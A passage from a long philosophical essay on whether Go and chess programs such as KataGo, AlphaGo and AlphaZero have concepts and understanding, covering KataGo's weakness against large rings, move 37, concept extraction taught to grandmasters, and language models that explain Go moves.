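Someone who thinks of concepts as abilities could reply to the sceptic that KataGo has the concept within a limited range. It judges ordinary groups well enough to beat any professional, which would be hard to explain if it couldn't tell living groups from dead ones. But under the rules, a ring's status is as definite as any other group's, so it isn't a borderline case that a good concept might leave open. If KataGo has a concept here, it may be slightly different from ours, something like "alive, provided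 the group doesn't form a large ring", which would agree with ours in nearly every game that people have played.

The range may be limited because KataGo had few large rings to learn from. A commenter (probably Wu) on the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* estimates that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur naturally in less than 0.1 per cent of games. That would be fewer than 4,200 of the 4.2 million games in the training run that Wu first published. The commenter suggests that judging rings correctly takes a more complicated method, which isn't worth the network's capacity when large rings are so rare. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common and cause no trouble.

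This explains the mistake but doesn't fully answer the sceptic, since a concept should help with unfamiliar cases. The explanation is also less convincing for the later networks, which had trained on rings for more than a year or through nine rounds of attacks. They still lost to rings of another size or with different stones inside. Tseng and colleagues write that these differences hardly matter to a human defender.

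Wu's explanation suggests instead that KataGo has the concept but gets one of the calculations behind it wrong. Someone who counts the people round a table and forgets where they started will get too high a number, but they still know what counting is. The paired positions support this reading, because closing the ring was enough to change KataGo's judgement. Tseng and colleagues' claim that the programs "fail to represent" ring shapes therefore seems too strong, since something in the network responds when a ring closes, even though its judgement is then wrong.

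Other evidence fits less well. About two fifths of the way through its training, the second adversary was already consistently beating KataGo's raw network by capturing large groups with few liberties, and most of those groups weren't rings. This attack rarely worked when KataGo used 4,096 simulations. The raw network therefore seems to have a wider problem with large groups, which search usually corrects but often doesn't when the group forms a ring.

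Several experiments could separate a missing concept from one that KataGo applies wrongly:

- **More paired positions.** Researchers could compare many rings with nearly identical groups that don't close, and add other unusual shapes. If KataGo fails only on the rings, a single faulty calculation is likely. Errors on all sorts of unfamiliar groups would suggest that it has learned which shapes tend to live, and not what makes them live.
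- **A probe for life and death.** A probe fitted to ordinary groups could be tried on rings. If it reads "alive" for a dead ring, and KataGo then plays elsewhere as if the group were safe, the network is using its usual representation but has given it the wrong value. If the probe reads "dead" and KataGo still ignores the danger, the representation has little influence on the move.
- **A change to the activations.** An experimenter could give the channels in layer 26 the values they have when the ring is broken. KataGo also predicts who will own each point, so there would be several results to check. If it now expected to lose the ring's points, lowered its estimate of winning and, where a rescue was still possible, tried to save the group, the rest of its judgement would be intact.

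The attempts at repair already provide some evidence of this kind. If one faulty count were responsible, we might expect correcting it for some rings to correct it for all. Instead, the networks learned to defend the rings they had trained on but kept losing to new ones, so they seem to have learned separate remedies. But training can suppress a mistake in familiar positions without correcting its cause, so the original network may still have had a single fault.

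## Are the new strategies new ideas, and can people learn them?

AlphaGo Zero's variation of the 3-3 invasion was new to professionals, but that doesn't show whether the program had a new idea about corners or had only found moves that win. People had already asked the same question about move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in March 2016.

### What "one in 10,000" measured

AlphaGo, playing Black, put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth. Players call this a shoulder hit and usually make it on the fourth line, against a stone on the third. It gives the opponent territory along the edge in exchange for influence towards the centre. The higher the line, the more territory the opponent gets, and players generally thought a shoulder hit on the fifth line gave away too much.

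Fan Hui said that the move "goes against all conventional teaching" and that no experienced human would have played it, according to Google Arts & Culture. Google estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000.

AlphaGo itself produced the one-in-10,000 estimate. It could do so because its training had begun with predicting human moves, about 30 million of them from 160,000 games between strong amateurs, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Nobody could check the estimate by counting how often people had played the move, since the position had almost certainly never occurred before. Google gives the same estimate for the other famous move, Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which was the only game he won.

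Moves as unlikely as move 37 aren't rare. Before it was played, there were about 325 empty points on the board. If 200 of the legal moves in a typical position each have a probability of one in 10,000, together they have a probability of 2 per cent, and a game of 240 moves would contain about five of them. Most would be blunders, but professionals admired move 37 because it was unlikely and also seemed to be good.

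AlphaGo, which played move 37, learned partly from human games, so it wasn't self-taught. Those games let it estimate how likely a person was to play the move. AlphaGo Zero couldn't have made that estimate, because it never learned what people play. But the human games can't have taught AlphaGo that the move was good, because people hardly ever played such moves. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that AlphaGo must have learned the move's value when it trained against itself. Bailey adds that a second training run might never have explored such moves, so another AlphaGo might not have played it.

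The search also had to explore a move to which the network had first given a low probability. In AlphaGo Zero's search formula, an untried move gets an exploration bonus of U = c_puct · P · √N, where P is the network's probability for that move and N is the total number of visits to all moves. If P is 0.0001, U is only 0.004 · c_puct after 1,600 simulations, but 0.1 · c_puct after a million. AlphaGo's search differed in its details, but the example shows how a long search can reach a move that the network rates as very unlikely.

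### Was the move creative?

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden calls an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. She distinguishes three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploring what an existing style allows, and changing the style itself so that previously unthinkable ideas become possible.

Move 37 fits the second kind best, because the rules had always allowed it and AlphaGo found it by exploring. It is also a modest example of the first kind, since it combines a shoulder hit with the fifth line. Whether it fits the third kind depends on whose style we mean. Players had something close to a rule against the move, and Fan Hui credits AlphaGo with freeing them from tradition. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*, Lee said in 2026 that he had prided himself on creative Go until AlphaGo made him realise how limited his perspective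 was. But in that case the players changed their style, while AlphaGo had no such rule to give up and had only given the move a low probability.

The philosopher Marta Halina applies a different standard in *Insightful Artificial Intelligence* (2021), one from comparative psychology, where researchers ask whether an animal solves a new problem by trial and error or by working it out first. Halina argues that AlphaGo's tree search is a form of mental scenario building, since the program tries out moves and replies before it plays. She also argues that AlphaGo lacks another part of creative problem solving, because it can't apply what it has learned about Go to other problems.

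Discover's *Go, Go AlphaGo* also makes the natural comparison with trying things out in the mind, describing the program as playing out the rest of the game in its "imagination". AlphaGo's scenarios are accurate because its designers gave it the exact rules of Go, whereas an animal must learn what will happen if it drops a stone into a tube of water.

A sceptic can object that a program needs no ideas to find good moves, only search and a way to score the results. A simple chess program that tries every sequence of five moves will sometimes find a brilliant queen sacrifice. The move may surprise everyone, but the program has only found a sequence that ends in checkmate. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* similarly describes AlphaGo's algorithms as known techniques combined with excellent engineering, with no new insight.

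This objection works well for the chess program because its search reaches the end of the game. At move 37 in Go, perhaps 200 moves remain. AlphaGo's search could follow only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations, so it had to rely on its networks' judgement of the positions it reached. If there was an idea behind move 37, it was in that judgement. The networks may have responded to something that would also make a high shoulder hit good in other positions, or they may have been right about this one for no general reason.

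We can't tell from a single move whether a strategy is a new idea. But an idea should apply to more than one position, so someone who learns it from a few examples should find better moves in other positions, where merely copying the example moves shouldn't help.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find such ideas in AlphaZero's chess and teach them to grandmasters. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, in practice something one player can pass on to another to help solve a task. This definition is more demanding than that of McGrath and colleagues, who define a concept as a function that assigns a number to each position, because it requires the concept to be useful.

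The researchers began by comparing two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training, 75 Elo points apart. They kept only positions in which the two versions chose different moves, since any concept involved was likely to be difficult. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search rated highest and several worse lines from the same search. They assumed that the best line was rated highest because it either contained more of some concept or avoided it.

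They then looked for a list of weights v, one for each activation in a layer, that would tell the good line from the bad ones. For a concept that the good line contains more of, the calculation is

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the layer's activations after t moves of the good and the bad line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Suppose there are only two activations, which are 3 and 1 in the good line and 1 and 2 in the bad one. The weights 1 and 0 give scores of 3 and 1, so they put the lines in the right order using only the first activation. Keeping ‖v‖₁ small favours such short descriptions. (A list of zeros would also satisfy the condition as written, so the calculation needs some minimum difference too.)

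Schut and colleagues checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. With weights from layer 19, the right order held in 99 per cent of new cases for concepts about which pieces are on the board, 92 per cent for a set of strategic themes and 76 per cent for terms from Stockfish. When they pushed AlphaZero's activations towards the weights for a strategic theme, the raw network solved more puzzles on that theme. This is causal evidence, which a probe alone can't provide, but it concerns themes that people already knew.

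### Checking that a concept is useful and new

Most of the candidates were useless or familiar. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They chose the latest version that agreed with the final program on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions for a concept. They trained it to imitate AlphaZero's moves in some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The student improved more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 100,000 rounds of self-play.

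Schut and colleagues tested for novelty by comparing 17,184 positions from human games with the same number from AlphaZero's. For each collection, they put the network's activations in a table and calculated its rank, the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows. In layer 19, the rank was 7,857 for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. The raw boards had ranks of 730 and 728, so a greater variety of boards can't explain the difference.

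They then tried to rebuild each concept's weights from a limited number of patterns found in the human games, and again from the same number found in AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the error with the human patterns minus the error with AlphaZero's. They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of patterns they tried, which removed another 27.1 per cent. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

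The "novelty score" measures whether a concept is easier to describe with patterns from AlphaZero's games than with patterns from people's games, so a high score doesn't prove that the concept is new to people. A grandmaster may know an idea well but rarely get to use it. The researchers also extracted the concepts from AlphaZero's own games, so we would expect patterns from those games to fit them somewhat better even if people already knew them.

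### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues presented the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, one rated between 2600 and 2700 and three between 2700 and 2800. First, each player tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Then they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred move and its main lines. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

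The researchers reported percentages. The table gives the corresponding numbers of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

All four players improved, but one of them by only a single puzzle. Nearly half of the total gain came from the player who had started at zero. If studying had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse on the second set, all four would improve one time in sixteen. The second set may also have been easier, since it contained different puzzles.

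A larger problem is that every grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles on the tested concepts. They may have learned what kind of move AlphaZero tends to play in general, or that the obvious move was probably wrong. Schut and colleagues had controlled for this in the student network experiment by training another network on random positions. They could have made the same comparison here with a second group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games.

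The players' comments help a little. In one chess puzzle, the grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3 at once, while AlphaZero preferred to move it to g5 first. When Black attacks the bishop by moving a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3, but the pawn move has made Black's king easier to attack. In one continuation, this makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, even without an immediate win.

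After seeing the solution, the grandmaster explained that the pawn on h6 made one of Black's plans worse and gave White something to attack. AlphaZero had provided only moves, so this explanation was the player's own. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before study and two of four new ones afterwards. In one of the new puzzles, the right move forced a black rook into a passive position before White began to play on the other side of the board. This differs from the earlier trick with the bishop, so the player can't have found it just by copying.

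Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the concept, but missed it in a different puzzle afterwards. The researchers suggest that this concept may be harder to learn or need more examples. Scoring by exact moves may also understate how much players learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but chose another.

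Schut and colleagues describe many of the discovered concepts as familiar chess ideas that AlphaZero combines or applies in ways that go against traditional principles. They linked the concept with the bishop move to space and to recapturing pieces. This would be the first kind of creativity in Boden's classification, the combination of familiar ideas. It would also explain how grandmasters could understand the solutions without being taught any new terms.

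Learning an idea from a program's play doesn't show that the program has the idea. An engineer can learn a principle of flight from a bird's wing, though neither the wing nor the evolution that shaped it has any idea of the principle. The grandmasters might have worked out why AlphaZero's moves succeed in the same way. The results are somewhat better evidence that the program has the idea, because the researchers used the network's activations to choose which positions belonged together. But they pushed the activations only for known themes. To show that AlphaZero relies on one of the new concepts, they would have to push the activations for that concept and see whether AlphaZero's moves change as expected.

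### Did professional Go players improve?

Game records show what happened in Go once professionals could study with strong programs. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to judge more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. A move's score is 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance it loses compared with KataGo's choice. If KataGo's move gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 52 per cent, the score is 97.

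The average score had changed little for 66 years, but it rose after strong programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. Karlsson claimed in a popular essay that the weakest professionals had become better than the strongest of earlier times. Karlsson later corrected the claim, because the graph showed the uncertainty around the average, not the range of players' scores.

Shin and colleagues also found the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. Players reached this new move sooner after the programs appeared. The table shows how the average scores changed, as estimated by the study's statistical model. The baseline is the score of all other moves before the programs appeared.

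| | Before strong programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 (baseline) | +0.60 |

Professionals' new moves used to be worse than their other moves and are now almost as good. This fits the idea that professionals learned to find good new moves, but it doesn't show that novelty caused their general improvement, and Shin and colleagues leave that question open.

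The researchers tested whether players had just memorised KataGo's favourite moves. About 40 per cent of human moves matched the program's choice, but the rest still showed an improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99 per cent of games had left all known sequences by move 21. Replies to an opponent who had departed from the program's choice improved too. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself to the earlier part of the database. If players had been copying new sequences from programs, many of their moves should no longer have counted as new, but the result hardly changed.

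In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, tuesdaybornwhale, a competitive player, finds none of this convincing. Go players memorise sequences for one corner at a time, and early in the game the corners hardly affect each other. A position can therefore be new as a whole while every part of it is familiar. In one of the player's own games, the position by move 7 matched none in a database of 80,000 games. Up to move 36, both sides had played only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

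This also weakens the other tests. Early in a game, KataGo often rates more than ten moves as about equally good, and professionals know many of them. A player can depart from the program's first choice, or answer an opponent who has done so, and still be playing from memory.

Shin and colleagues looked only at the first 60 moves because an earlier study had found learning mainly there. tuesdaybornwhale finds this the most discouraging part, because the most important decisions usually come after move 60, and players who had understood the new patterns should have handled the later fighting better too. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) examined 749,190 moves and also found that professionals improved especially early in the game, while their moves came to resemble the program's more closely.

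The gain is small when measured in points of territory. On tuesdaybornwhale's computer, changing komi by one point shifts White's winning chance at the start from 44 to 60 per cent. At that rate, an improvement of 0.6 percentage points equals about 0.04 points of territory per move, or a little over one point for the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60. One point can decide a game between professionals, but players could gain that much by memorising better joseki.

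The criticism of the memorisation tests seems right to me about corner sequences, but it doesn't show that players learned nothing else. A player has to choose which corner sequence, or joseki, suits the rest of the board, and memorising its moves isn't enough to make that choice. Play after move 60 is also so varied that better understanding might take much longer to show. A fairer test would find the first move that is new within its own corner and check whether the replies to it have improved.

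### A teacher who doesn't speak

Professionals who study with KataGo see its preferred moves, the likely continuations, its estimate of who will win and the expected score, but no explanation of why a move is good. *Advancing Human Understanding with Deep Learning Go AI Engines* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2022) compares this to learning from a teacher who can only point. It lists three conditions for learning from a teacher: the teacher knows more, the teacher can explain, and the student can understand. A Go program meets the first condition but not the second.

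They suggest that players make up for this by working like scientists. A player would form a plan or a hypothesis, such as "I lost because I misjudged that group", before looking at the program's choice, and then use the program to test it. A plan gives the moves a purpose, and the opponent or the program can show that the plan fails.

Suppose KataGo recommends a 3-3 invasion, and a player suspects this is because a nearby white stone makes Black's wall less valuable. The player can test this by removing the stone and running the analysis again. A different recommendation would support the player's explanation, but if KataGo still recommends the invasion, the player needs another one.

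Egri-Nagy and Törmänen don't test whether players who study this way improve faster. A hypothesis that survives many tests is still the player's explanation of why the move works, and it may be true of Go without describing how KataGo chose the move.

Lee Sedol has described how hard it is to explain the programs' moves. According to Financial News (2026), he could not understand the purpose of AlphaGo Zero's moves when it appeared. In September 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026) reported his view that a player who understands about three out of ten of a program's moves can be among the best. Lee added that after years of study, players understood the programs much better and had begun to play a human kind of Go again. If he is right, even top professionals play many moves without knowing the reasons for them.

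### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, has a reputation for playing like a program. Live in the Future reports that 37.5 per cent of his moves matched KataGo's in a 2022 study, compared with an average of 28.5 per cent for professionals. In April 2026, Asia Today reported him as saying that he used to look for fights, but that the way the programs played only to win seemed very creative to him, and he tried to become more like them. He also warned players not to give up their own style in the process.

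In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, so he had two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts this advantage at about 18 points. He lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. Before the match, he said that beating a program in an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

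The time limits helped him too. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating while he was thinking. A Go teacher interviewed in Lantz's *Go Lives* said that another strong program, FineArt, wins about 90 per cent of its casual two-stone games against professionals, who get a minute per move. If Shin Jin-seo had had a 10 per cent chance of winning each game, his chance of winning at least two out of three would have been less than 3 per cent. The longer time limit, his months of preparation and his strength probably all raised his chance above 10 per cent, but three games can't show by how much. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports him saying that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

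The same article quotes the professional Park Jung-sang, who thought that without ten years of learning from programs, winning even with three handicap stones would have been difficult. This is an informed guess, because nobody can test how Shin Jin-seo would have played if he had never studied with a program. Still, Shin's wins are better evidence of general skill at Go than Kellin Pelrine's victories over KataGo. Pelrine relied on one particular error in KataGo's play, while reports of Shin's wins describe territory, fighting and a careful endgame.

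In the second game, Shin Jin-seo both copied and used his own judgement. KataGo invaded at the 3-3 point, and Shin chose a complicated joseki that professionals know from studying programs. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that the players completed 53 moves in about five minutes, settling roughly a quarter of the board. At that speed, he was almost certainly playing from memory. He also had a reason to choose this joseki, because a smaller open area gave KataGo fewer chances to make up the handicap.

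At move 102, he had no sequence to follow. He could connect his stones and wait, or cut a large white group in two. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, KataGo gave fighting a lower chance of winning, and he had planned to avoid it. He checked his remaining time, decided he could read the position out, and made the cut, which secured his advantage.

His success with the joseki doesn't show how well he understood it, because KataGo followed it to the end. In the first game, KataGo had approached one of his corners with an unfamiliar high move, and he struggled to find a good answer.

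## Does having such concepts amount to understanding?

Suppose a self-taught network has the concept of a ladder, meaning that something inside it tracks whether a ladder works, its moves depend on that, and it handles ladders it has not encountered before. Many people would still hesitate to say that it understands ladders, let alone Go.

Philosophers often describe understanding as a grasp of how things are connected. Wittgenstein called it "seeing connections", and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* lists several similar recent accounts. By this description, a player could have the concepts of a ladder and a ko and still not understand a position where one stone affects both. A network might then come to understand Go simply by learning how its concepts are connected.

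Some critics think a Go program lacks something that more concepts wouldn't supply. They disagree about whether the missing thing is meaning, a stake in the game, the ability to cope when the game changes, or a grasp of reasons.

### Symbols without meaning

The philosopher John Searle is best known for a thought experiment from 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book about the shapes of the characters. In 1999, Searle described a version with chess. A man who can't play chess sits in a room and receives symbols that mean nothing to him. They stand for chess positions, but he doesn't know that. He looks them up in a book, passes out other symbols and wins the game. People outside conclude that he understands chess, and they are wrong. The argument behind both stories is this:

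1. A program only manipulates symbols according to their form.
2. To understand something, a thinker needs symbols or thoughts that mean something to that thinker.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their form isn't enough to give them meaning.

Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, however well the program plays. His argument still applies when the parameters come from self-play, as AlphaGo Zero's did, because the man in his Chinese room could have a list of those parameters instead of a rule book and do the arithmetic by hand.

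The largest network in KataGo's first published run had 20 blocks, most of them with two layers of 256 filters. Evaluating a single position requires about 8.5 billion multiplications, which would take the man in Searle's room 270 years at one per second. Daniel Dennett objected to Searle's original story partly on grounds of scale. We picture someone leafing through a book, and our confidence that nothing in the room understands may come from that picture. Searle would answer that making a calculation longer does not turn it into understanding.

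A better reply is possible in the case of Go. The Chinese word for rice refers to something outside the room, and the man can't connect the word to rice by shuffling characters, but a Go stone doesn't refer to anything. Two people can play Go without a board by calling out coordinates. In the same way, a game in a computer's memory is a game of Go, not just a description of one. The third premise is hard to apply to Go because its symbols refer to so little outside themselves.

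Searle could grant all this and point out that the man still doesn't know he is playing. One answer is that we should ask whether the whole system, including the book, understands, rather than just the man. Searle replied that the man could memorise the book, so that the whole system is inside him, and still understand no Chinese. This reply works less well for a game. Someone who worked through thousands of Go games in this way might notice that a connected set of ones disappears when the last empty point next to it is filled. He would then know what a capture is, because that is all a capture consists of. He could never learn in a similar way that a certain Chinese character means rice.

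This shows that someone can learn Go from the symbols alone, not that AlphaGo Zero has done so. It also doesn't answer part of Searle's objection. AlphaGo Zero has no information about what a game is, whether people play Go, or whether it has an opponent who might be disappointed. A person who understands Go normally knows these things. But they are facts about Go's place in human life, and a player doesn't need them to see why a stone on Q16 stops a ladder.

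### Caring about the game

In a 1979 article, the philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". He couldn't consistently object that a program never touches real stones, because in a 1985 book on artificial intelligence he used chess to explain what a formal system is and emphasised that the pieces can be made of anything.

Haugeland developed the idea in a long 1998 essay, again using chess. A piece of wood is a rook only because of the rules about how rooks move. If a rook seems to move diagonally, someone who takes it to be a rook can't just accept this. They look again, ask whether the piece was a bishop all along, or accuse the opponent of cheating. If none of this resolves the problem, they have to stop treating what is on the table as a game of chess. Haugeland calls this insistence a commitment. Without it, he argues, a player only responds to shapes and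 doesn't grasp rooks as rooks.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, built on this in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He contrasts reckoning, the kind of calculation computers already do extremely well, with judgment. A system capable of judgment would distinguish the world from its own representation of it and care enough about getting the world right to revise that representation when the two conflict.

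Applied to Go, the argument is that captures and living groups exist only because of the game's standards, so grasping them requires a commitment to those standards, which a Go program doesn't have. If so, the program doesn't grasp captures or living groups, even if it responds to them perfectly.

A defender of the program can reply that training on wins supplies a standard. If a player loses from a position that the network rated highly, the estimate was too high, whatever anyone thinks of it. *Mechanistic Indicators* describes two philosophical accounts that would support something like this reply for language models. On one, it is enough that other people can assess whether the system has applied a concept correctly. On the other, which Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière defend, training gives internal states functions that they can fail to perform, much as in Dretske's and Millikan's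 accounts of representation. On either account, we could say that KataGo is mistaken when it treats a dead ring as alive.

Haugeland and Smith could accept that KataGo makes mistakes and still say that people, not the program, set the standard for what counts as a mistake. When AlphaGo Zero was trained, DeepMind's code compared the network's estimates with the results of games and adjusted its parameters. If the programmers had reversed the sign of every result, the same procedure would have trained the program to lose as skilfully as possible, and nothing in the program would have prevented this. AlphaGo Zero doesn't insist on the rules either, because its search only considers legal moves. If a fault in the software let White move twice in a row, a human opponent would stop the game, but the network would evaluate the resulting position much like any other.

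I think people differ from programs in having something at stake in the game, but it is less clear that this difference concerns understanding. A professional who is bored with Go and plays only for the money still knows why a ladder fails. Haugeland could answer that even this player insists on legal moves, and that he means a commitment to the game, not a wish to win. But a few lines of code can reject an illegal move and end the game, and he wouldn't count that as commitment, because the program has nothing at stake. His objection therefore doesn't depend on how the network represents ladders or uses those representations, so no probe or intervention could answer it. Someone who doesn't already think that understanding requires a stake has little reason to accept it.

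### New boards and new rules

Marcus and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell point to the programs' narrowness, which is easier to test. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), Mitchell emphasises that programs like AlphaGo can do only the task they trained on. People who understand something can usually still use it when circumstances change a little. If a program has to retrain whenever the game changes, that suggests it has learned something narrower than understanding.

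AlphaZero's mastery of three games does not settle whether having such concepts amounts to understanding, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random parameters. It used the same learning method for Go and chess but transferred nothing that the Go network had learned.

AlphaZero's use of a separate network for each game is weaker evidence against its understanding of Go than it seems. A Go professional who takes up chess is also a beginner, although they bring some habits with them, such as asking what the opponent threatens. A network's concept of a threat might also be useful in another game. But AlphaZero's Go network has inputs and outputs designed for a Go board, so it can't take in a chess position at all, and we can't tell whether any of its concepts would transfer.

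KataGo provides a closer test because one network learned several versions of Go. Wu notes that almost all the major Go programs modelled on AlphaZero can handle only one board size and one set of rules. He trained KataGo on every size from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19. Training games randomly used one of two forms of the ko rule, and either allowed or forbade players to fill their own last liberty. He also varied komi, usually by about a point but occasionally by much more, and gave Black extra starting stones in 5 per cent of games, on boards large enough for this.

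The network's input includes the rules for the current game. To help the network adjust to the size of the board, some layers take the average of a channel over the whole board and multiply it by

(b − 14) / 10,

where b is the board's width. This factor is −0.5 on a 9-by-9 board, zero on a 14-by-14 board and 0.5 on a full-size board. Later layers can use the result to treat the same local pattern differently on different boards.

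KataGo therefore doesn't need a separate network for each board size, and much of what it has learned can't depend on the exact positions of points on a 19-by-19 grid. But this isn't yet the kind of transfer Mitchell has in mind, because KataGo trained on all these sizes. I estimate from Wu's figures that about 40,000 of its 4.2 million training games used the smallest one. The matches he reports against other programs were all on full-size boards, and he describes no test on a size left out of training.

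We could test a network's understanding by changing the game so that some Go knowledge still applies and some doesn't. For example, we could join the left edge of the board to the right edge and the top to the bottom. A group with two eyes would still be safe, because the rule on capture is the same. Every joseki would be useless, because there would be no corners. A ladder would never reach an edge and would eventually run into the stones where it began, so a player would have to work out again who wins the chase. Leaving 13-by-13 boards out of training would also be a start, but it would reveal less, because a network trained on both 12-by-12 and 14-by-14 boards might manage the missing size without much understanding.

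A person who understands Go could predict most of this before playing. If KataGo's network, with its filters wrapped around the edges, still recognised living groups but stopped valuing the old corner points, that would partly answer Mitchell. If it kept playing for corners that no longer existed, that would support her. KataGo's trouble with large rings already shows that its knowledge can fail to carry over to unusual positions, even under the ordinary rules.

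### Giving reasons

The philosopher Alison Hills has set out in detail what it takes to understand why something is so. On her account, a person who understands why a ladder fails, when the reason is a black stone on Q16, can normally do six things:

- follow someone else's explanation of why it fails;
- explain it in their own words;
- conclude from the stone on Q16 that the ladder fails;
- draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, such as a black stone on K10;
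- identify the stone as the reason, once they know that the ladder fails;
- identify the reason in the similar case.

A Go network might have the third and fourth of these abilities, which only require reaching the right conclusions. It can't follow an explanation or give one. Researchers can find out which stone matters by removing stones and watching the evaluation change, as Zhou and colleagues did with KataGo, but then the researchers identify the reason, not the network. If all six abilities are necessary for understanding, the network doesn't understand why the ladder fails.

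In *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable*, Park (2022) considers whether the first AlphaGo was easier to explain than its successors because its policy and value networks were separate. He compares the policy network's work to thinking of hypotheses and the value network's to picking the best explanation.

Merging the networks affects explanation less than Park's comparison suggests, because AlphaGo Zero still has two separate outputs. Neither output is a reason in Hills's sense. If one move has an average value of 0.6 and another has 0.2, we know which one the program rates higher but not what makes it better.

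The usual reply is that masters often can't explain their moves either. A professional may say only that a move felt right. If understanding a move requires being able to explain it, then even the best players in the world don't understand many of their moves.

Hills could accept this. It makes sense to say that a player found a brilliant move without understanding why it was good, and players say this about themselves. They can also usually follow an explanation when someone else offers one. The reply shows that people and programs can play well without much understanding of why their moves are good, but it doesn't show that programs have any such understanding.

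A more ambitious reply is that Hills asks too much, because a player might grasp the reason without having words for it. Other philosophers emphasise the ability to cope with new situations and predict what would happen if things were different. By that standard, a network that correctly changed its judgement as the stone moved from Q16 to D16 or K10 would understand a good deal about ladders. I find this more plausible for ladders than for influence, because a change on the board can isolate what decides a ladder, while even professionals disagree about what makes a wall valuable.

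### Go programs that can talk

*Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis* (2025) describes MasterMind-Go, a language model trained to play Go and comment on it. The model learned to predict the board after a move, reproduce KataGo's evaluations and explain positions using examples from Go books.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, went further with LoGos, a general language model that analyses a position in words before choosing a move. They took ten million positions from human games and used KataGo to list good moves, continuations and winning chances for each. They trained the model on this data, 100,000 human comments, and worked solutions from mathematics and programming. Then they trained it by trial and error, rewarding it for choosing moves that KataGo ranked highly and for estimating the winning chance correctly.

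On 1,000 test positions, the larger version of LoGos chose one of KataGo's candidate moves 88.6 per cent of the time. A network that imitates top amateurs and professionals did so 87.8 per cent of the time. Ma and colleagues also asked strong amateurs to judge a sample of LoGos's answers.

| | Explanation right | Explanation ambiguous | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 121 | 60 | 37 |
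| Move wrong | 4 | 1 | 3 |

LoGos gave a wrong explanation for about one in six of its right moves. It sometimes misused Go terms, and some of its ambiguous explanations were general enough to fit almost any opening. This isn't surprising, since the rewards depended on the move and the estimate, not on whether the explanation was true.

The written analysis seems to help LoGos play. When Ma and colleagues first trained the smaller version on bare moves, without the candidates and continuations, it stayed below 50 per cent even after practice, compared with 88 per cent for the full method. But the bare moves also gave it less information to learn from, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from reasoning in words.

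LoGos isn't self-taught, and its explanations don't give KataGo's reasons. KataGo supplied moves and numbers, and LoGos learned to produce suitable text to go with them. LoGos could satisfy more of Hills's list than AlphaGo Zero can, but only when its explanations are right. We would also want to know whether those explanations are connected to how it chooses its moves.

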